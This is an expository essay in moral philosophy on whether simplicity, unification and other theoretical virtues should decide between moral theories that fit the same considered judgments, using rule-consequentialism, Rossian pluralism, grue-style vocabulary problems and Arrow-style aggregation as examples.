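# Simplicity and other theoretical virtues in the choice between moral theories

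## Choosing between moral theories that fit the same judgments

A theoretical virtue is a feature of a theory, other than its agreement with the evidence, that people count in its favour. Simplicity is the best-known example. When two scientific theories predict the same observations, scientists often prefer the one with fewer assumptions. Many moral philosophers similarly favour theories of right and wrong that rest on few principles, or that trace many duties to a common source. Moral philosophers disagree about whether this preference is justified.

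The evidence for a moral theory consists largely of judgments about cases, and people have made only finitely many of them. Suppose a theory only has to sort acts into wrong and not wrong. Six judgments settle six cases, but each further case could go either way, so ten further cases leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete sets of verdicts that all agree with the original six. Several different sets of principles may also yield the same verdicts. Fit, the degree to which a theory's verdicts agree with the judgments people hold on reflection, therefore rules out some theories but leaves more than one.

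### Judgments, theories and reflective equilibrium

A moral theory is a systematic account of what makes acts right or wrong. According to Julia Driver's *Moral Theory* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a theory should supply a criterion of right action and explain why the acts that meet it are right, and it may also offer a procedure for deciding what to do. The procedure can differ from the criterion. Someone who thinks the right act is the one with the best results can still advise people to follow rules of thumb. The explanation matters most for choosing between theories, since two theories can count the same acts as wrong but differ on what makes them wrong.

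Moral theories are tested against considered judgments, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls held that the person judging should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He also excluded judgments people make hesitantly, though Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is no reason to discard a judgment before reflection begins. A considered judgment may concern a single case ("she should have stopped to help") or a general claim ("racial discrimination is unjust").

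Rawls's method for testing theories against these judgments is reflective equilibrium. One begins with considered judgments and looks for principles that would account for them and extend to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, one of them has to be revised or given up. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong may judge that it is permissible to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, and so add an exception to the principle. Someone else may find the principle so compelling that he gives up the judgment. The process continues until principles and judgments agree. Any judgment can be revised, and Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points".

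The method of reflective equilibrium has a narrow and a wide version. In the narrow version, a person matches principles to their initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide version, which Rawls and most of his followers preferred, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as human psychology and personal identity. Neither version guarantees a unique result, and Rawls conceded that even one person might be able to reach more than one equilibrium.

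### Six verdicts and three theories

For example, a person might hold the six considered judgments in the table below (the second case is Driver's). Three theories, M, P and C, match all six.

M has one basic principle, that an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value for human well-being if nearly everyone in each new generation internalised it, counting the burden of getting them to do so. This is a simplified version of the rule-consequentialism that Brad Hooker defended in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). The full principle, stated in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, also gives some priority to the worst off and, if two codes are equally good, selects the one closer to conventional morality.

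In M, the principle determines the code, and the code determines the verdict in each case. Hooker argues that the best code has separate and fairly plain rules against harming and promise-breaking, with a further rule to prevent disaster. If its only rule were "maximise the good", people would soon realise that others were ready to steal or kill whenever that would do the most good, and trust would collapse. The best code also requires people to help those in need until their sacrifices add up to a significant loss over their lives, because a more demanding rule would take too much effort to teach. All of this rests on factual guesses about how people would behave, which are taken as true in the example.

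P is a list of duties in the style of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. He called such duties "prima facie", but the clearer modern term is "pro tanto", which means that a duty always counts for or against an act but other duties can outweigh it. P has three duties: keep promises, do not harm, and help others. It has no principle from which they follow. P also holds that harming someone is ordinarily worse than failing to help them, and that the duty to help weakens as the helper has to sacrifice more. The right act, according to P, is the one that best satisfies the duties on balance.

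| Case | Verdict | How M yields it | How P yields it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya breaks a promise to drive a colleague to the station, because she would rather watch a film | Wrong | The code's rule on promises | The promise counts, and nothing weighty opposes it |
| Malory breaks a promise to take Chris shopping, because Sam's pipes have burst and he needs help at once | Not wrong | The rule on promises has a well-understood exception for emergencies | Helping outweighs the promise |
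| A man takes a sick stranger's medicine by force to treat two others who are just as sick | Wrong | The rule against harming has no exception for gains of this kind | Not harming outweighs helping |
| A woman knocks over a bystander, bruising him, to reach a drowning child | Not wrong | The rule to prevent disaster | The harm is slight and the help is great |
| A walker leaves a collapsed man without calling an ambulance, to avoid missing a bus | Wrong | The rule on helping | Helping counts, and nothing weighty opposes it |
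| A nurse who gives a tenth of her pay to charity every year keeps the rest | Not wrong | She already bears the lifetime cost that the rule on helping demands | Her sacrifices weaken the duty to give more |

C consists of only the first two columns of the table. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann calls a theory of this kind a "shopping list" of directives that do not apply to future cases, and doubts that it counts as a theory. C nevertheless fits all six judgments perfectly.

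Hardly anyone would accept C. The obvious objection is that a moral theory should cover every case, and C covers only six. Adding an instruction to toss a coin in all other cases would meet this objection, and the theory would still agree with every judgment the person has made. It would presumably conflict with her judgments about new cases once she made them. She would be right to expect this even before making them, so something other than fit with her existing judgments must justify the expectation.

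M and P are harder to separate, since both are general and both are sensible. If they gave different answers about a seventh case, considered judgment could again decide between them, but there is no guarantee that such a case exists. Philosophers have methods for constructing a theory that gives the same verdicts as a rival. Derek Parfit used no such method when he argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best forms of the Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist traditions support the same principles about which acts are wrong. Many critics doubt that he succeeded. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, grants him the result but points out that the three theories still give conflicting explanations of why those principles are correct. On the Kantian theory, they are correct because everyone could rationally will them; on the contractualist theory, because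 nobody could reasonably reject them; and on the consequentialist theory, because their acceptance would make things go best. No further verdict could decide between these explanations. Philosophers of science use the term "underdetermination" for the parallel situation in which rival theories account for all the same observations but contradict each other about what lies behind them.

Wide reflective equilibrium might help to choose between theories that fit the same judgments, because it considers background theories as well as verdicts. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the method, required the background theories to support a set of principles on grounds partly independent of the judgments that the principles already match. Otherwise the same evidence would count twice. According to Levy, in *How Not to Argue for Rule-consequentialism (Or Any Other Moral Theory)*, Hooker defends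 his theory by narrow methods because he thinks theories of rationality and human nature are consistent with many moral theories and so will not help to decide between them. Levy rejects that way of arguing for a moral theory. If Hooker is right about the background theories, the choice between M and P depends on fit and the theoretical virtues. If Levy is right, other considerations may narrow the choice, though, as Rawls conceded, more than one equilibrium may remain.

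### The positions at stake

M is an example of principle monism, the view that all moral duties derive from one basic principle. The most familiar monist theory is utilitarianism, whose single principle is to promote well-being. P is an example of principle pluralism, the view that there are several basic duties with no common source.

Particularists reject the choice between M and P because they hold that sound moral judgment does not depend on general principles, whether one or many. They don't support C either, because they expect a sensible person to go on judging new cases well, and C implies nothing about them.

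A separate dispute is whether there are moral facts for these theories to describe. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao uses "moral realism" broadly, for the view that there are moral truths in a demanding sense of "truth", whether or not those truths depend on human minds. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Among them, error theorists think that moral claims rest on a false presupposition and are all untrue, while non-cognitivists think that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe moral facts. The dispute bears on simplicity because a realist can ask whether simpler moral theories are more likely to be true, and an anti-realist who values simplicity needs a different reason to prefer them.

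### Which virtues ethicists appeal to

Writers on ethics openly appeal to theoretical virtues, but they do not agree on a list. Zhao collects four examples in a footnote. Shelly Kagan asks for simplicity, power and overall coherence. Hooker's list includes generality, foundational unity, codifiability (roughly, that rules can capture the theory) and commensurability (roughly, that competing considerations can be compared). Mark Timmons lists consistency and explanatory power, and Driver lists systematicity, depth, simplicity, coherence and accuracy.

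No item appears under the same name on all four lists. Simplicity is on Kagan's and Driver's lists, and Hooker's foundational unity is similar, since a theory with one foundation has few basic principles. Driver uses "accuracy" to mean fit with the phenomena, which in ethics are our considered judgments. She also wants a moral theory to be applicable, so that people can use it to work out what to do, a requirement we would not place on a theory of the stars.

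The items can conflict, and Driver describes the conflict that matters most for M and P. She writes that because moral theory aims to systematise, the simplest account is preferable, which discourages theorists from positing several basic values. But the pluralist account agrees best with moral intuitions.

Some preferences for unity may themselves be considered judgments. Rawls allowed considered judgments at every level of generality, including abstract conditions on what a moral view should be like. A person who is convinced on reflection that morality must have a single source could count that conviction among the judgments a theory has to fit. This gives her a reason to favour M, but not one that a pluralist shares, since he may hold the opposite conviction just as firmly. An argument meant to persuade both of them therefore has to show why simplicity or unity should count.

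### Breaking ties and trading off fit

A theoretical virtue can either break ties between theories that fit the judgments equally well, and do no more than that, or be traded off against fit, so that it can outweigh some loss of fit. Someone who prefers M to P because both match the six verdicts and M has fewer basic principles is using simplicity to break a tie.

A seventh case comes from the review of Hooker's book. Molly could save hundreds of children from blindness by giving away her entire fortune. The reviewer reads Hooker's limit on sacrifice as letting her keep the money, and wonders whether this agrees with the considered intuition that people must sometimes give up their own projects for a greater good. If our judge thinks that Molly must give, P fits that judgment, because a large enough good can outweigh even a very large sacrifice, but M, with Hooker's limit, does not. If the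 judge still prefers M for its simplicity, and revises her judgment about Molly to match it, she is trading fit for simplicity.

The second use is far more contentious. Zhao uses "radical moral theorizing" for the project of seeking theories whose virtues frequently outweigh their conflicts with existing judgments. Ross took the opposite view, writing that "loyalty to the facts" is worth more than "a hastily reached simplicity". That remark rules out accepting a worse fit with our judgments for the sake of simplicity, but it doesn't rule out using simplicity as a tie-breaker. To reject M, a follower of Ross who accepted the tie-breaker use would still need to show either that M fits our judgments less well than P or that M only seems simple.

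Using a virtue only to break ties is safer than trading it off against fit, but it settles fewer choices. Exact ties may be rare among the theories that people actually defend, and theories that fit equally well can also tie on the virtue. Baumann finds that simplicity does not separate Parfit's three theories, because they share their mid-level principles and their fundamental principles look about equally simple. Trading off requires a way to decide how much loss of fit a gain in simplicity can justify. Zhao thinks that realists have one, because they can ask how much each feature raises or lowers the probability that a theory is true. If the only reason to prefer simple theories is that they are easier to use, Zhao sees no comparable way to weigh simplicity against fit, and the argument may support only breaking ties.

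## What simplicity, unification and explanatory power mean for a moral theory

Anyone who wants to weigh simplicity against fit, or even to break a tie with it, has to say what makes one moral theory simpler than another. M is simpler than P if we count basic principles, since M has one and P has three duties. But M's principle includes a definition of the best code, and M takes about fifty words to state in plain English, slightly more than P. There are also several other measures of simplicity.

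### Short theories and sparse worlds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, syntactic simplicity (or elegance) depends on how many basic principles a theory has and how concise they are. Ontological simplicity (or parsimony) depends on how many kinds of thing the theory posits. The two often conflict. For example, positing Neptune added an unseen object to the solar system but let astronomers explain the orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics.

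The syntactic simplicity of a moral theory depends on its basic principles, basic concepts, weights and exceptions. Basic concepts are those the theory uses without defining, such as "harm" in P. A weight is a quantity we can adjust to make the theory match more judgments. P has at least two: how much worse it is to harm than to fail to help, and how quickly the duty to help weakens as the sacrifice grows. M also has a weight, because "nearly everyone" has to mean some share of the population, and Hooker's full principle needs another for how much extra the worst off count. An exception is a clause that suspends a principle in certain cases, as in "never lie, except to a murderer". P avoids exceptions by letting duties outweigh one another, which shifts some complexity from exceptions to weights.

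One theory is clearly more parsimonious than another if it posits only some of the things that the other posits. Philosophers usually count kinds of thing, and pay less attention to the number of individual things of each kind. Richard Yetter Chappell considered what follows for theories of welfare, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists include only pleasure, while pluralists add other things, such as knowledge and friendship.

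In *Parsimony in Theories of Welfare* (2021), Chappell argued that parsimony gives no reason to prefer the hedonist's shorter list of goods. Hedonists presumably don't think the world is likely to contain fewer pleasures just because it would then contain fewer valuable items. So once we accept that a type of thing exists, we may not need to worry about how many instances it has. Hedonists and their opponents accept that pleasure, knowledge, friendship and the property of being good for someone all exist. They disagree only about which of the first three have that property.

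The argument also applies to M and P. Supporters of both accept that there are promises, harms and acts of help, and that some acts are wrong. P may need a further moral property, since its duties are only pro tanto. But M needs the idea of one outcome being better than another, so neither theory is clearly simpler in this respect.

Chappell acknowledged that his argument might not work against other kinds of simplicity. A commenter suggested that the real objection to pluralism is about explanation, because a pluralist has to accept, without further explanation, that several very different things are good for us and that nothing else is. Chappell agreed that this made more sense of the objection. The discussion also raised a similar problem for monists. Someone who thinks that our good is whatever we would want under ideal conditions has to explain why those conditions matter rather than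 others. A defender of M has to explain why the test of a code is what would happen if nearly everyone internalised it, rather than everyone or half of all people.

Critics of pluralism sometimes appeal to Ockham's razor, the maxim that entities should not be multiplied beyond necessity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* separates two readings of it. On the weaker reading, we should remove anything that explains nothing. On the stronger reading, fewer things are better even if each of them explains something. P passes the weaker test because each of its duties is needed for some verdict. Without the duty to keep promises, P would no longer imply that Priya is wrong to stay in and watch a film. Without the duty not to harm, it would allow the man to take the stranger's medicine, and without the duty to help, it would allow the walker to leave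 the collapsed man. So an objection to P needs the stronger reading, which is much harder to justify. A pluralist could even use the weaker reading against M, since P's duties yield the same six verdicts without any principle behind them. That would support only agnosticism about a common source, because a lack of evidence for something is not by itself evidence that it doesn't exist.

A moral theory can be elegant or parsimonious and still be hard to use. Utilitarianism takes about fifteen words to state: an act is wrong if and only if another available act would produce more well-being. But to apply it exactly, a person would have to compare the effects of every available act on everyone it would ever affect. M is hard to apply at first, because someone has to work out which code is best, but its rules are fairly easy to follow after that. P uses everyday concepts but requires judgment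 whenever duties conflict. C is the longest of the three and by far the easiest to use, but it covers only six cases.

### Unification and explanatory depth

Simplicity and unification are closely related, as the definitions collected in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) show. A simpler theory explains the same facts as its rival with fewer theoretical requirements, while a more unifying theory explains more kinds of fact with the same amount of theory. A theory whose only duty is to keep promises is simpler than P in the sense that it has fewer principles, but it unifies less because it implies nothing about the stolen medicine or the collapsed man.

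Michael Friedman, who made unification central to the philosophy of explanation in the 1970s, held that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we must accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher later proposed counting patterns of argument, so that a theory unifies if it lets people derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns. M has one such pattern, which is to conclude that an act is wrong because the best code forbids acts of that kind. P arguably has one too, which is to list the duties that apply, weigh them and follow the balance. But P leaves much of the weighing to judgment, so its pattern could yield almost any verdict, and Kitcher gave little credit to such loose patterns.

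Someone could also try to unify P by relabelling it, calling an act "dutiful" if it best satisfies P's three duties on balance. P then becomes a single principle, "do only what is dutiful", which is much shorter than M. But its substance is the same, because the definition of "dutiful" contains all three duties and both rules for weighing them. In *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, Scorzato (2012) warns that a supposedly unifying scientific theory may likewise be an artificial combination of old ones. He thinks unification is real progress only if it lets us drop some of the old assumptions.

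As a similar safeguard, Friedman counted a claim as a single claim only if nobody could divide it into parts that were acceptable on separate grounds. "Do only what is dutiful" fails this test, because a person could have good grounds to accept the duty to keep promises and none to accept the duty to help. M does better because its principle doesn't mention promises, harm or help, so a defender of M can drop the three duties from the basic assumptions if Hooker is right about what the best code contains.

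Explanatory depth is the distance between a theory's basic principles and the verdicts they explain. Zukerman lists two ways to measure depth in science, by how far back a theory traces the causes of an event and by how many questions it answers about what would happen if things were different. The second is easier to apply in ethics, since principles don't cause acts to be wrong in any ordinary sense. C implies nothing about whether it would have been permissible for Malory to break her promise if Sam had only wanted help with a crossword. P implies that it would not, because the promise outweighs so small a favour. M also covers changes in human nature. If people found it easy to learn a more demanding rule on helping, the best code would presumably contain one, and the nurse would have to give more. P doesn't explain why the duty to help weakens as it does.

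A deeper theory need not be simpler. Suppose someone asks why the best code has any authority, and M's defender adds to the theory that everyone has reason to accept rules that promote well-being. This makes M deeper, but it also makes M longer and adds the concept of a reason.

Writers use "explanatory power" in different ways. Zukerman finds that some use it to mean making the facts less surprising, while Mackonis derives it from unification, depth and simplicity. The second use suits moral theories better, because they have to explain facts that are already unsurprising, such as that it is wrong to break a promise for the sake of a film.

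| Measure | M | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic principles | One | Three duties, with two rules for weighing them | Six separate verdicts |
| Length in English | About 50 words | Slightly fewer than M | Over 100 words, and more with each new case |
| Basic concepts | Several, some technical, such as expected value | A few everyday ones, such as promise and harm | All those needed to describe the cases |
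| Weights | The share that counts as "nearly everyone"; in Hooker's version, the priority of the worst off | At least two | None |
| Exceptions | None in the principle, some in the code | None | None |
| Kinds of thing posited | About the same as P | About the same as M | Wrongness and whatever the cases contain |
| Unification | Duties and verdicts from one principle | Verdicts from three duties | None |
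| Depth | Two steps, by way of the code | One step | None |

### Short in one vocabulary, long in another

The principles "Do not murder" and "Do not kill" are both three words long, but only the second needs exceptions, for self-defence and perhaps for other cases. "Murder" already excludes killing in self-defence, so the first principle is short only because English has a word with the exceptions built into its meaning.

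The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to pose a similar problem for science. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. In English, "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis. But in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise), speakers would need to mention the date to define "green", and "all emeralds are grue" would be the simpler hypothesis.

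One can construct moral words of the same kind. Say that an act "harmises" someone if it harms them before 2100 or breaks a promise to them from 2100 onwards. An act "promarms" someone if it breaks a promise to them before 2100 or harms them from 2100 onwards. "Do not harm" is short in English, but in a language with only the new words it would become "do not harmise anyone before 2100, or promarm anyone from then on". Speakers of that language would find "do not harmise" simpler, and would think that the English principle was the one that changed in 2100.

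Every harmful act so far violates both "do not harm" and "do not harmise". But unlike someone studying emeralds, a moral philosopher can judge imaginary future cases now. Nearly everyone would condemn an assault in 2101, yet it wouldn't violate "do not harmise". Philosophers can therefore reject that principle because it doesn't fit considered judgments, but this doesn't show that "do not harm" is simpler. A subtler definition of "harmise" could also make the switch depend on some feature that nobody has yet thought to ask about.

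John Norton finds the same difficulty in physics. In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, he describes how opinions of Einstein's general theory of relativity changed. In 1919 the *New York Times* reported that no more than twelve people in the world could understand it. By the 1970s a standard textbook praised it as having the simplest geometric foundation of any theory physicists had ever conceived, and called Newton's theory complicated by comparison. The reversal depended on the textbook's use of "coordinate-free, geometric language". Norton concludes that the advice to prefer simple descriptions is empty until somebody chooses a language, and that it is good advice only if the language suits the facts. He therefore doubts that simplicity is evidence of truth in its own right, since physicists who have found a suitable language already know a good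 deal about the facts.

Norton's point suggests a worry about P. English has short words for promising, harming and helping, probably because people have long thought them important. P may be short because moral convictions had already shaped the vocabulary. If so, treating its brevity as further support for P counts those convictions twice.

Some philosophers draw the stronger conclusion that simplicity is trivial, because any theory can be stated extremely briefly in some language. Scorzato disagrees, arguing that a scientific theory has to connect with things people can measure, and that its length should include the definitions that make this connection. He thinks that if a theory has rich enough consequences, the concepts invented to make its principles very short will often be impossible to measure.

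Ethics has no measuring instruments, but a similar requirement would stop a pluralist from gaining anything by relabelling P. To apply "do only what is dutiful" to the man who takes the medicine, she has to explain "dutiful" in terms of harm and help, and that explanation is as long as P. The requirement is less effective against "harmise". Scorzato concedes that his requirement does not rule out "all emeralds are grue", which he regards as too thin to be a realistic theory. A defender of "harm" therefore needs another reason to treat it as more basic than "harmise".

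### Natural properties

One well-known answer is that green is a more natural property than grue. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties mark real similarities between things, while others are arbitrary groupings. If he is right, we should compare theories by stating them in words that name natural properties, and "all emeralds are green" really is simpler than "all emeralds are grue".

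Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, uses this idea to defend simple theories against awkward cases. His main example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Most philosophers reject it because of Gettier cases, in which a person has a justified belief that is true by luck, such as when someone reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Weatherson replies that the meaning of a word should be a reasonably natural property that makes most of our firm opinions true. If no natural property matches all our opinions, the best candidate will make some of them false.

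Weatherson holds that a good philosophical theory faces few counterexamples, has no unacceptable theoretical consequences, uses theoretically significant concepts, and is simple. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief does badly on the first criterion but may still be the best theory overall. He finds support in ethics, where philosophers count it against utilitarianism that it often recommends acts that seem wrong, but rarely treat such cases as an instant refutation. However, a theory that disagreed with virtually all our intuitions would be false for that reason alone.

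His approach also explains what is wrong with relabelling. Weatherson's carpet and the Battle of Agincourt share the property of belonging to the set that contains just the two of them, but that property is too "gruesome" to be of interest. Similarly, C could be restated as a theory with one condition, that an act is wrong if it is on the list, but no one would think that the acts on the list form a natural kind.

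It is much less clear whether M or P does better. According to P, an act can be wrong because it breaks a promise, because it harms someone or because it fails to help, which makes wrongness look like three different properties that share a name. Peter Klein raised a similar objection to Weatherson, that "justified true belief" may itself cover two different things, because a belief's truth can be part of what justifies it or can merely coincide with its justification. M gives wrongness a single definition, but the boundary it draws at "nearly everyone" is arbitrary. Weatherson regards the colour blue as not very natural for a similar reason, since it is a fairly arbitrary division of the spectrum.

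Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's thought experiment about Moral Twin Earth gives philosophers a separate reason to suspect that there is a natural moral property. People on Moral Twin Earth use the word "wrong" much as we do, to guide their conduct and to blame each other, but their judgments follow a different moral theory. We would seem to disagree with them about what is wrong. Yet if the word referred to whatever property its users' judgments followed, their word and ours would refer to different properties, and we would not be disagreeing. According to Mokriski (2020), in *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth*, several theorists have used Lewis's view to solve this problem. Their proal, called reference magnetism, is that one moral property is so natural that both words refer to it, even though the two populations apply them differently. If this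 is correct, ethics has a privileged vocabulary, and theories that are short in that vocabulary are not short merely because of how English developed.

It is hard to tell which moral properties are natural. Scorzato thinks there is no convincing account of natural kinds even in science, where progress often comes from concepts that look strange at first, as quarks did. Scientists can at least see whether a new concept leads to good predictions. In ethics, a monist can insist that well-being is natural and that "promise or harm or failure to help" is not, while a pluralist can say that promises and harms are perfectly natural. Each appears to rely on the view in dispute.

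Moral Twin Earth also may not require a natural moral property. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, uses the principles by which we interpret other people, together with some assumptions about what is right and wrong, to explain why "wrong" keeps its reference. Even if there is a privileged property, a theory of what "wrong" means leaves a practical question open. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know all about both our moral property and theirs and still wonder which to consult in deciding what to do.

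### Combining the virtues

Even if everyone agreed on what the virtue terms meant and ranked moral theories by each virtue, they would still have to combine those rankings to choose a theory. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn discussed the same problem in 1977, listing five standard criteria for a good scientific theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that two scientists could accept all five and still rationally choose different theories, partly because the criteria are ambiguous and partly because people weigh them differently.

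Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, thinks the problem of ambiguity reduces to the problem of weighing. In Kuhn's example, Copernicus's astronomy used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's, but predicting a planet's position took as much work in both. We can remove the ambiguity by treating mathematical economy and ease of computation as separate criteria, but then we have to weigh them against each other. M and P are similar, since M has fewer principles and P is shorter.

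Kuhn believed that there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no neutral way to choose among them. Okasha asks whether there are any at all. He adapts a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about combining voters' rankings into a single ranking for society. Okasha treats each virtue as a voter and each theory as an option. If there are at least three theories, no method of combining the rankings meets all four of these conditions:

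- The method gives an overall ranking, however each virtue ranks the theories.
- If one theory is better than another on every virtue, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how each virtue ranks those two, and not on how it ranks any others.
- No virtue is a "dictator". A virtue is a dictator if the theory that does better on it always ranks higher overall.

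Majority voting is the obvious method to try. Suppose we compare M, P and utilitarianism on fit, depth and brevity, and get the following results.

| Virtue | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | P | M | Utilitarianism |
| Depth | M | Utilitarianism | P |
| Brevity | Utilitarianism | P | M |

P beats M on two virtues out of three, M beats utilitarianism on two, and utilitarianism beats P on two. Each theory loses to one of the others, so there is no overall ranking.

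One way out is to let fit be a dictator, so that we always prefer the theory that fits the data better. Someone who uses simplicity only to break ties already does this. Okasha calls the arrangement a serial dictatorship, because we apply the remaining virtues one at a time when theories fit equally well, and it meets the other three conditions. He sees two drawbacks. We would have to rank the remaining virtues, and it is unclear, for instance, whether simplicity should come before scope. Always preferring the better-fitting theory is also a mistake if some of the data are wrong, because a theory that matches errors in its data can do worse on new cases.

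Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's method uses only rankings, which don't show how much better one option is than another. Sen showed that Arrow's result no longer follows if we have that information and can compare amounts across voters. Bayesians, who measure degrees of belief as probabilities, already choose theories this way. They multiply a theory's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Suppose these figures are 0.3 and 0.2 for one theory, and 0.1 and 0.5 for another. The first theory wins by 0.06 to 0.05. If we change the second theory's 0.5 to 0.8, the second theory wins by 0.08 to 0.06, although the order of the theories on each criterion hasn't changed.

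According to Okasha, comparing percentages can be enough. If our judge thinks that Molly must give up her fortune, P fits all seven of her judgments and M fits six. M therefore has about 14 per cent less fit than P and 67 per cent fewer basic principles. But the second figure depends on how we count principles. If "do only what is dutiful" counts as one principle, M's advantage in simplicity disappears. Sen's solution needs meaningful amounts of simplicity, so in ethics it depends on an answer to the problem of vocabulary.

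Other philosophers respond to Okasha's argument in different ways. The first condition may be too strong. M has one basic principle whatever the judge thinks about Molly, so a method may never have to deal with some of the possible combinations of rankings. Michael Morreau has examined the argument with a model he calls Toy Science, in which the only criteria are fit and simplicity. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes that we grade theories on a common scale instead of ranking them. *Scientific rationality by degrees* (2017) accepts that no method meets all of Arrow's conditions but argues that a choice can still be rational enough.

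Okasha doesn't think Sen's solution leads to a single correct method. Once we have enough information to avoid Arrow's result, many methods meet the conditions, which is the situation Kuhn described. Two people might agree on how well M and P do on every virtue and still choose different theories because one gives more weight to depth. In Kuhn's view, neither need be irrational.

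## Whether the simpler of two equally fitting moral theories is likelier to be true

Suppose M and P agree on every case that anyone will ever judge. Someone may still prefer M because it is more elegant or because a single principle is easier to remember, but these are not reasons to think M is true. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober (2026) writes in *Ockham's Razor* that the central question about parsimony is when and why it matters to evaluating a hypothesis. For a moral realist, the question is whether having one basic principle makes M more probable than P.

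Philosophers who appeal to simplicity often just point out that scientists do so too. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, asked whether the analogy holds. He collected four accounts of why simpler scientific theories might be more likely to be true and applied each to two philosophical disputes. The first is between physicalists, who think mental states are nothing over and above physical states, and dualists, who think they are something further. The second is between realists, who think properties such as redness exist in addition to red things, and nominalists, who think they don't. Huemer concluded that none of the four accounts naturally supports physicalism or nominalism.

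Neither dispute is about ethics, and the later debate was mostly about other subjects too. Darren Bradley, replying to Huemer in 2018, concentrated on the same two disputes and mentioned ethics only briefly, on questions such as whether moral properties are natural. Sober (2015), in *Parsimony in philosophy*, discussed whether there are moral facts at all, alongside arguments about God, numbers and the external world. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, took his main examples from the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of science. None of them asked whether there is one basic duty or several. Zhao did, but his argument develops one of the accounts that Huemer had tested, so those accounts are covered first.

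### The success of science

One account starts from the fact that scientists have discovered many truths. The best explanation of this is that their methods tend to lead to the truth. Preferring simple theories is a central part of those methods, so simplicity is probably a sign of truth. This reasoning may be circular, since we may be relying on simplicity when we judge that explanation the best. Bradley rejected the account for this reason, even for scientific theories.

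Huemer left the problem of circularity open and objected that philosophy has had no success comparable to that of science. Philosophers have not reached the kind of consensus that physicists have, and their theories have not led to new technology or impressive predictions. One could still argue by induction that what works in science should work in philosophy, but the strength of that induction depends on how similar the two are. Scientists rely more on experiments, for example, and most of their hypotheses are about things that could have been otherwise, while philosophers often take their claims to be necessary truths. We can't tell from the argument from success whether these differences matter, because it doesn't explain why simple theories do well in science.

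Ethics is in the same position. Utilitarians and followers of Ross still disagree, and we have no agreed list of true moral theories to check whether the simple ones did better. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, adds that much of the evidence for simplicity in science comes from work with noisy data, where complex models tend to fit random errors. He argues that philosophers can't use this evidence, because unreliable intuitions usually err systematically, and that science gives only weak support to the kind of parsimony philosophers need. If we hold fit equal and take our considered judgments to be correct, this account gives M only that weak support.

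### Counting the rival theories

Two more of Huemer's accounts concern prior probability, which is how probable a theory is before we consider the evidence. One of them relies on complexity having a lower limit but no upper limit. However many basic duties a theory has, there could be another theory with more. The probabilities of these possibilities have to add up to 1, so they can't all be equal and must eventually become very small as the number of duties grows. For example, we might give a probability of 1/2 to there being one basic duty, 1/4 to there being two, 1/8 to three, and so on.

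The probabilities must fall eventually, but they needn't fall from the start. We could give one duty a probability of 10 per cent, two duties 20, three 30, four 20 and five 10, and then keep halving. These figures also add up to 100 per cent, but they make three duties more likely than one. Huemer recognises that such a peak is possible and replies that it would seem arbitrary, since we would wonder what was special about three. His reply makes a steady decline look more natural, but it doesn't prove that the probabilities decline steadily.

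Huemer illustrates the account with the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who posited Neptune but could have posited two new planets, or three, or 83. Huemer thinks physicalism and dualism differ from this case because the question of how the mind relates to the body has only a few answers. Bradley disagrees, arguing that physicalists posit one kind of substance, dualists posit two, and nobody can rule out in advance that there are three or more.

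Basic duties seem more like planets than like minds and bodies, because a pluralist could keep adding duties to P without end, such as a duty of gratitude and then a duty to make amends. This gives the account some force against long lists. But M's defender accepts P's duties and claims that they have a common source, so she isn't simply offering a shorter list. In Huemer's view, such a reduction is not really a use of Ockham's razor, because both sides accept the same things, as they did in Chappell's dispute about welfare. Whether P's duties have a common source is a yes-or-no question, and the lack of an upper limit on complexity doesn't help answer it.

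Huemer's other account of prior probability favors simple theories without assuming that the truth is likely to be simple. Complex theories may outnumber simple ones, so that each complex theory gets a smaller share of the probability. With seven candidate duties, for example, seven theories include exactly one duty, 21 include exactly two, and 35 include exactly three. If each number of duties is equally likely, a particular three-duty theory is a fifth as likely as a particular one-duty theory.

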